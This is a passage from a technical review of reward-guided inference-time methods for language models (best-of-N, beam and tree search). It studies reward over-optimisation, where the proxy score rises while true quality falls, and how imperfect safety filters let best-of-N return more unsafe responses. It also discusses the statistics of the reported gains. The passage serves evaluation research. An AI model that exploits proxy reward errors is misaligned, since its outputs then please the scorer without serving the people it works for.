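Another option is to replace the single score with a model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) do this in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, which lets them represent preferences that run in a cycle. From N samples, their method computes a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats more than half the time, according to that model. This solves the problem of cycles, but an inaccurate preference model is still a problem because the method's guarantee depends on the model's error multiplied by a measure of coverage.

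### Finding the hacking threshold

Beyond a certain setting, which Khalaf and colleagues call the hacking threshold, true reward falls while the guide's score keeps rising. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates this threshold from a sample of responses with both guide scores and true rewards. It first converts each guide score to a percentile u. The percentile of the response chosen by best-of-N has density N · uᴺ⁻¹, so one sample is enough to calculate the average true reward for every N. The algorithm then finds the N at which this average stops rising.

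The method needs a source of true rewards, such as a stronger judge that is too expensive to use on every response. This is practical for occasional calibration, but the judge's errors carry over to the threshold.

Khalaf and colleagues give a proof that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward under best-of-N either moves in one direction or has a single turning point as N grows, but this claim is too general. Suppose responses have a true reward of 1 if their guide scores are between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1 percent, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward is then 0.9ᴺ − 0.5ᴺ + 1 − 0.999ᴺ. It rises from 0.40 at N = 1 to 0.61 at N = 3, falls to about 0.10 at N = 100 and reaches 0.99 at N = 5,000. A single peak is guaranteed if true quality rises and then falls once as the guide's score increases. That is plausible for many guides, but it is safer to plot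 the whole curve than to stop at the first peak.

The experiments include proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on up to 80,000 comparisons from a larger reward model. Some runs used wrong labels for a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between annotators. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell, and tuning N avoided the fall. In others the proxy was misleading from the start, so the best setting was no steering.

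### Errors in a safety filter

Many systems first reject responses that a safety model flags as harmful, then choose the highest-scoring response among the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that if the filter misses a few unsafe responses and the reward model scores them highly, unsafe responses become more common among the returned responses than among the samples. If 1 percent of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response, best-of-100 returns an unsafe response 63 percent of the time, and best-of-500 does so 99 percent of the time.

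The researchers tested this with 714 harmful prompts and 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each. Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses, and a separate classifier checked whether the selected ones were safe. With Beaver, a reward model from the PKU-Alignment project, the share of unsafe selections rose from 9.1 percent with one sample to 13.4 percent with 256. With a different reward model, Skywork, it fell to 6.8 percent. Both tests used the same candidates and filter, so the difference came entirely from how the reward models ranked the responses.

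Pessimistic selection limits how much more common unsafe responses can become, but it can't remove those the filter has already accepted. With Skywork, pessimistic selection was slightly less safe than best-of-N, at 8.7 percent, because it relied less on a reward model that happened to favour safe responses.

### Does selecting midway make it worse?

Wachi and colleagues suspect that tree search amplifies such errors more than best-of-N does, but their theory doesn't cover tree search because it requires independent samples. There are good reasons for the suspicion, though the size of the effect depends on the kind of errors the guide makes.

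Suppose a response has ten chunks, and each sampled chunk has a 1 percent chance of making the guide badly overrate the text so far. Best-of-16 and a search with 16 candidates per step both generate 160 chunks, so each has an 80 percent chance of at least one such error. If the error persists in the score of the finished response, both methods are likely to select that response. But if the guide scores the finished response correctly, best-of-16 is unaffected, while a search that keeps only one prefix at each step has already discarded the alternatives. Search is therefore more vulnerable to errors that affect only the scores of unfinished text, which guides tend to score least reliably.

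*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) argues that repeated selection favours the prefixes whose scores are most inflated by error. It finds that a wider beam reduces the problem, because several bad prefixes must then outrank the good ones, but doesn't remove it. With 16 independent candidates and a 1 percent error rate, the chance of four or more overrated prefixes in one round is only about 0.002 percent. However, candidates in later rounds aren't independent. At W = K = 4, a single overrated prefix has four continuations, and if they all inherit its inflated score, they fill the beam in the next round.

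*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) treats best-of-N as a beam search with a depth of one. It also cites a 2021 reinforcement learning result from outside language models, in which deeper tree search with a learned value function could lower performance.

Search can fail even when the guide has no errors. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs examples where beam search with an exact value function discards the best branch unless the beam width grows exponentially with the length of the response. A value summarises many possible continuations, so a branch with many decent endings can outrank one with a rare excellent ending. This failure would also look like a search that performs worse than its scores suggest, but a more accurate guide wouldn't fix it.

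Repeated selection may also move the text further from the base model, but a higher KL divergence wouldn't prove that search is closer to the point where response quality peaks. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, and they warn against using KL to compare how hard different methods optimise.

Several groups have measured the decline directly for best-of-N, in some cases with thousands of samples. The evidence for preference-guided search is more scattered. Two earlier results are consistent with over-optimisation. Gold reward dropped when Zhou and colleagues' narrowest search sampled more continuations of gpt2-xl's summaries, and Rafailov and colleagues' wide beams produced overlong summaries. But Zhou and colleagues' standard beam search beat best-of-16 throughout, so at that scale the benefit of pruning outweighed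 any additional over-optimisation.

These results and the theory suggest, but do not show, that larger searches would reach their peak sooner than best-of-N. An experiment could test this by running both methods with the same guide at increasing budgets and plotting the gold reward against the guide's score for the finished responses. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-N and reinforcement learning looked much more alike on such a plot than when compared by KL divergence.

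### Signs of over-optimisation in the three tests

The most direct sign of over-optimisation is a guide score that keeps rising with the search budget while the gold reward or win rate falls. Results at a single budget can't show this. For example, best-of-16 and beam search caused losses on Llama-2-7b-chat's summaries, but these could be due to over-optimisation or to a guide that was misleading from the first few samples. Results for 2, 4 and 8 samples would help distinguish these explanations.

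In the sentiment test, a plateau in the gold reward is ambiguous because the classifier is already almost certain that the reviews are positive. Repeated praise, less variety between reviews and text that is no longer about a film would be better evidence that higher scores no longer mean better reviews. A second classifier, trained on different reviews, could also reveal whether the search has found phrases that only the original classifier overrates.

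For summaries, the features to track are length and unsupported details. If the gold reward rises only because summaries get longer, the gain will disappear among summaries of similar length. Gao and colleagues caution that a gold-reward test can't detect differences between the gold model and what people want, so people also need to read a sample of the highest-scoring summaries.

In instruction following, a raw win rate that rises while the length-controlled rate stalls suggests that the search is exploiting a preference for long answers. Other warning signs are growing disagreement between independent graders and more violations of instructions that a program can check. A win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one as the same loss, so researchers should also report how often the steered answer is much worse than the unsteered one.

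## How large the reported gains are

Even when a higher score reflects better responses, the way a paper expresses the gain can make it look larger or smaller. Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that W2S-AlignTree raises Llama-3-8B's summarisation score from 1.89 to 2.19, "a relative improvement of 15.9%". Zhou and colleagues report that search raises Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate from 34.4 to 37.9 percent. Relative improvements are harder to interpret for reward scores than for win rates, because only a win rate has a natural zero.

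### Percentages of a reward score

The score of 1.89 that the abstract gives for Llama-3-8B is its score with beam search, though the abstract reads as if it were the model's ordinary score. The unsteered model scores 1.57. The full gain is therefore 0.62 points, with 0.32 from beam search and another 0.30 from tree search. Ding and colleagues also write that tree search improves Llama-3-8B's UltraRM score from −9.53 to −7.56. That starting point is also the beam search score, which is worse than the unsteered model's −9.15. Measured from the unsteered model, the gain is 1.59 points instead of 1.97.

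The 15.9 percent comes from dividing 0.30 by 1.89. Adding a constant to every score leaves the reward model's predictions unchanged but changes this percentage:

| Constant added | Beam search | Tree search | Difference | Percentage gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 77% |
| 0 | 1.89 | 2.19 | 0.30 | 15.9% |
| 10 | 11.89 | 12.19 | 0.30 | 2.5% |

Percentages can't be compared between base models either. On gpt2-xl summaries, tree search leads beam search by 0.36 points, only slightly more than on Llama-3-8B, but this is a gain of 75 percent because beam search scores only 0.48. On gpt2-large, tree search raises the unsteered score from −0.60 to 0.41, but the percentage change is −168 because the starting score is negative.

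### From points to preferences

Differences between scores don't depend on where the scale's zero is set. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, tree search's 0.30-point lead over beam search corresponds to winning 57 percent of comparisons, and its 0.62-point lead over the unsteered model corresponds to winning 65 percent.

This reading requires the scores to be in the units of the reward model's training loss, so it fails if developers have rescaled them. The reward model also has to be calibrated, so that responses with a given lead win as often as the formula predicts. The gold model's accuracy doesn't show that it is calibrated, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, not on how much higher. If the model is overconfident and the true log-odds are half as large as the scores imply, a response with a lead of 0.30 is preferred 54 percent of the time.

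The lead also has to be about the same on every prompt. An average of 0.30 can arise in very different ways:

| Lead on individual posts | Average lead | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 on every post | 0.30 | 57% |
| 3 on a tenth of posts, 0 on the rest | 0.30 | 55% |
| 6 on a tenth of posts, −0.33 on the rest | 0.30 | 48% |

In the last row, people prefer the other method slightly more often, although this one has the higher average reward. Researchers who have the scores for each post can avoid the problem by applying the formula to each post's scores and averaging the results.

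*Best Practice* (2026) recommends calibrating automated scores by checking them against human judgements on a representative sample. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union.

### Scores near the top of the scale

Qwen2.5-7B's sentiment score is 4.36 with beam search and 4.79 with tree search, a difference Ding and colleagues call a 10.04 percent improvement. If every review scored its method's average, the classifier's probability of "positive" would be 78 percent without steering (a score of 1.26), 98.7 percent with beam search and 99.2 percent with tree search. Beam search would therefore add about 21 percentage points, and tree search another half a point. That half point would cut the probability of "negative" by a third, from 1.3 to 0.8 percent.

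NAAIMES calls an evaluation saturated when it no longer usefully separates high-scoring models. Whether that has happened here depends on the scores of the individual reviews. If successes score 5 and failures score −3, as in the earlier example, the share of failures falls from 8.0 to 2.6 percent, which would be a worthwhile improvement.

The Bradley–Terry formula converts the lead of 0.43 into a preference of 61 percent, but this figure is a poor guide to which text readers would choose, because the classifier learned to label single reviews rather than to predict comparisons.

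### What best-of-N already achieves

A win rate of 50 percent always means parity with the opponent, so differences in win rates are easier to interpret. The table splits Zhou and colleagues' length-controlled gains, in percentage points, into the part that best-of-N achieves with the same guide and the part that search adds.

| Base model | Zephyr: best-of-N gains | Zephyr: search adds | Tulu: best-of-N gains | Tulu: search adds |
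|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.4 | 1.8 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 3.6 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

Best-of-N accounts for about 70 percent of the total gain with the Zephyr pair and about a third with the Tulu pair. The total gains are similar, so search apparently recovers most of the gain that best-of-N misses with the Tulu pair. Search adds the least on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, possibly because its chunks were 100 tokens long, which leaves few opportunities to prune.

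### Sampling error with 805 prompts

AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are a sample of the requests people might make, and another sample would give a somewhat different win rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to estimate this variation. If each comparison is a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate p over n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.7 percentage points for a win rate of 37.9 percent over 805 prompts.

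This is only approximate for AlpacaEval, because the judge's use of probabilities makes the true error smaller, while the length correction adds some uncertainty.

If the steered and unsteered models had answered separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference between them would be √(1.7² + 1.7²), or 2.4 points. But they answered the same prompts. When GPT-4 Turbo's own answer is hard to beat, both models tend to do badly, and this shared effect disappears when we subtract one score from the other prompt by prompt. The error of such a paired comparison is:

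SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 · correlation · SE(A) · SE(B))

The correlation measures the extent to which the two models do well and badly on the same prompts. Zhou and colleagues don't report it, so the table shows several possible values for Llama-3-70B-Instruct with the Zephyr pair. By convention, a difference is statistically significant when it is at least about twice its standard error.

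| Correlation | Standard error of difference | Search over unsteered (3.5 points) | Search over best-of-4 (1.3 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 1.5 standard errors | 0.5 standard errors |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 1.7 |

The headline gain is therefore significant if the correlation is about 0.5 or higher, but the gain from adding search to best-of-4 isn't significant in any row. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the paired error is usually close to the error of a single model's score. Here that would be 1.7 points, as in the row for 0.5. Wang's data all come from tests with correct answers, so the rule may not hold for a judge's preferences. If the error here is 1.7 points, a lead of 1.3 points would need about 5,000 prompts to be significant.

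Search's ten leads over best-of-N average 1.7 points. They are more convincing together than individually, although they share prompts and so aren't independent. If the correlation between the gaps is 0.1, the standard error of their average is about 0.6 points and the lead is clearly significant, but at a correlation of 0.5 the standard error is about 1.1 points and the lead is not significant. Researchers with the individual judgements could settle this by averaging the ten gaps for each prompt and computing the standard error over the 805 averages.

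Even carefully computed standard errors may be too small if they leave out sources of variation such as the choice of judge. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 percent too small, which would make the true standard errors 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the reported ones.

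### Why three random seeds are not enough

For sentiment and summaries, both search papers report the standard deviation over three random seeds. This measures how much the average changes when the decoder draws different samples for the same posts, but not how much it would change with different posts.

Wang calls these two sources prediction noise and data noise, and gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions. Model A answers 50 correctly and model B answers 52. If each model answers every question the same way each time, its score doesn't vary between repeated runs. But the number of correct answers would typically vary by about 5 between different sets of 100 questions, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that B is better.

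Suppose tree search's lead over beam search on summaries varies from post to post with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With the 1,000 posts Zhou and colleagues used, the average lead would have a standard error of about 0.05. Chance would be unlikely to explain a lead of 0.30, but it could easily explain tree search's lead of 0.03 on gpt2-large. With 100 posts, the standard error would be 0.15, and even a lead of 0.30 would be borderline.

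Three seeds also give a poor estimate of prediction noise. If the averages are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the observed one. Wang recommends estimating the noise from the variation between answers to each question, which is much more precise with the same runs.

Additional runs are still useful because averaging several answers per prompt reduces prediction noise. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. With tree search, each additional answer requires a new search.

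The kind of error that matters depends on the claim. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Claims about the wider population need wider intervals, so two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not beyond it. A claim that tree search produces better summaries of Reddit posts is about the wider population.

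### Many chances to win

A table with many models, graders and settings will usually contain some large differences by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the usual 5 percent level. At least one pair showed a false difference in 19 percent of the simulations. Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 differences were significant when tested separately, but only three were still significant after correcting for the number of tests. In a re-analysis of another public comparison, *evalci* (2026) finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after such a correction.

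Both search papers contain larger gains than their headline figures. Zhou and colleagues' abstract omits their largest gain, 4.7 points for Llama-3-70B-Instruct with the Tulu pair. Ding and colleagues' headline gain of 0.30 points is somewhat above their average of 0.22, which is tree search's lead in summary scores over the best other method (including unsteered generation) across eight base models. The lead ranges from −0.06 to 0.64.

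Counting wins across a whole table guards against choosing a favourable example. Ding and colleagues' instruction-following results cover eight base models, two graders and two guide pairs, which gives 32 comparisons with each rival method. Tree search has the highest score in 25 of the 32. But a lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 1, and the published tables have no error bars. The next table therefore also shows a count that treats small differences as ties, up to 0.10 on the OASST1 reward model and up to 0.25 on UltraRM, which has a wider scale. These margins are a judgement, and standard errors would be a better basis for researchers who have the individual scores.

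| Tree search compared with | Higher / lower score | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 29 / 3 | 23 | 8 | 1 |
| Best-of-N | 30 / 2 | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| Beam search | 26 / 6 | 20 | 6 | 6 |

Nearly half of tree search's leads over best-of-N are small enough to count as ties. It has more clear wins against beam search than against best-of-N, but also more clear losses.

The 32 comparisons overlap heavily, because both graders score the same answers and each base model appears four times, so counting by model is more cautious. Tree search wins or ties every comparison with beam search on six of the eight models. It loses all four on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and loses two and ties two on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If the two methods were equally likely to do better on each model, tree search would do better on six or more of the eight 14 percent of the time. The count by model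 supports tree search, but it is much weaker evidence than the count of 26 to 6.

### Reading one result from start to finish

For Llama-3-8B summaries, Ding and colleagues report 1.57 for the unsteered model, 1.43 for best-of-16, 1.89 for beam search and 2.19 for tree search.

1. **Choose the comparison.** The lead over beam search, 0.30 points, is the relevant figure for whether the tree helps. The lead over the unsteered model, 0.62, measures steering as a whole.
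2. **Convert the difference.** Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 0.30 points correspond to a preference of 57 percent.
3. **Add the sampling error.** With a standard error of 0.05, as in the example with 1,000 posts, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.20 to 0.40 points, or from 55 to 60 percent. The actual interval requires the scores for each post.
4. **State the conditions.** Tree search had the best of nine settings and beam search had one, and the amount of computation may have differed. The grader is a reward model, not a group of readers.

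When Llama-3-8B summarised Reddit posts, tree search with tuned settings scored 0.30 reward points higher than beam search with fixed settings. If the reward model is calibrated and the lead is similar across posts, people would prefer the tree-search summary about 57 percent of the time.
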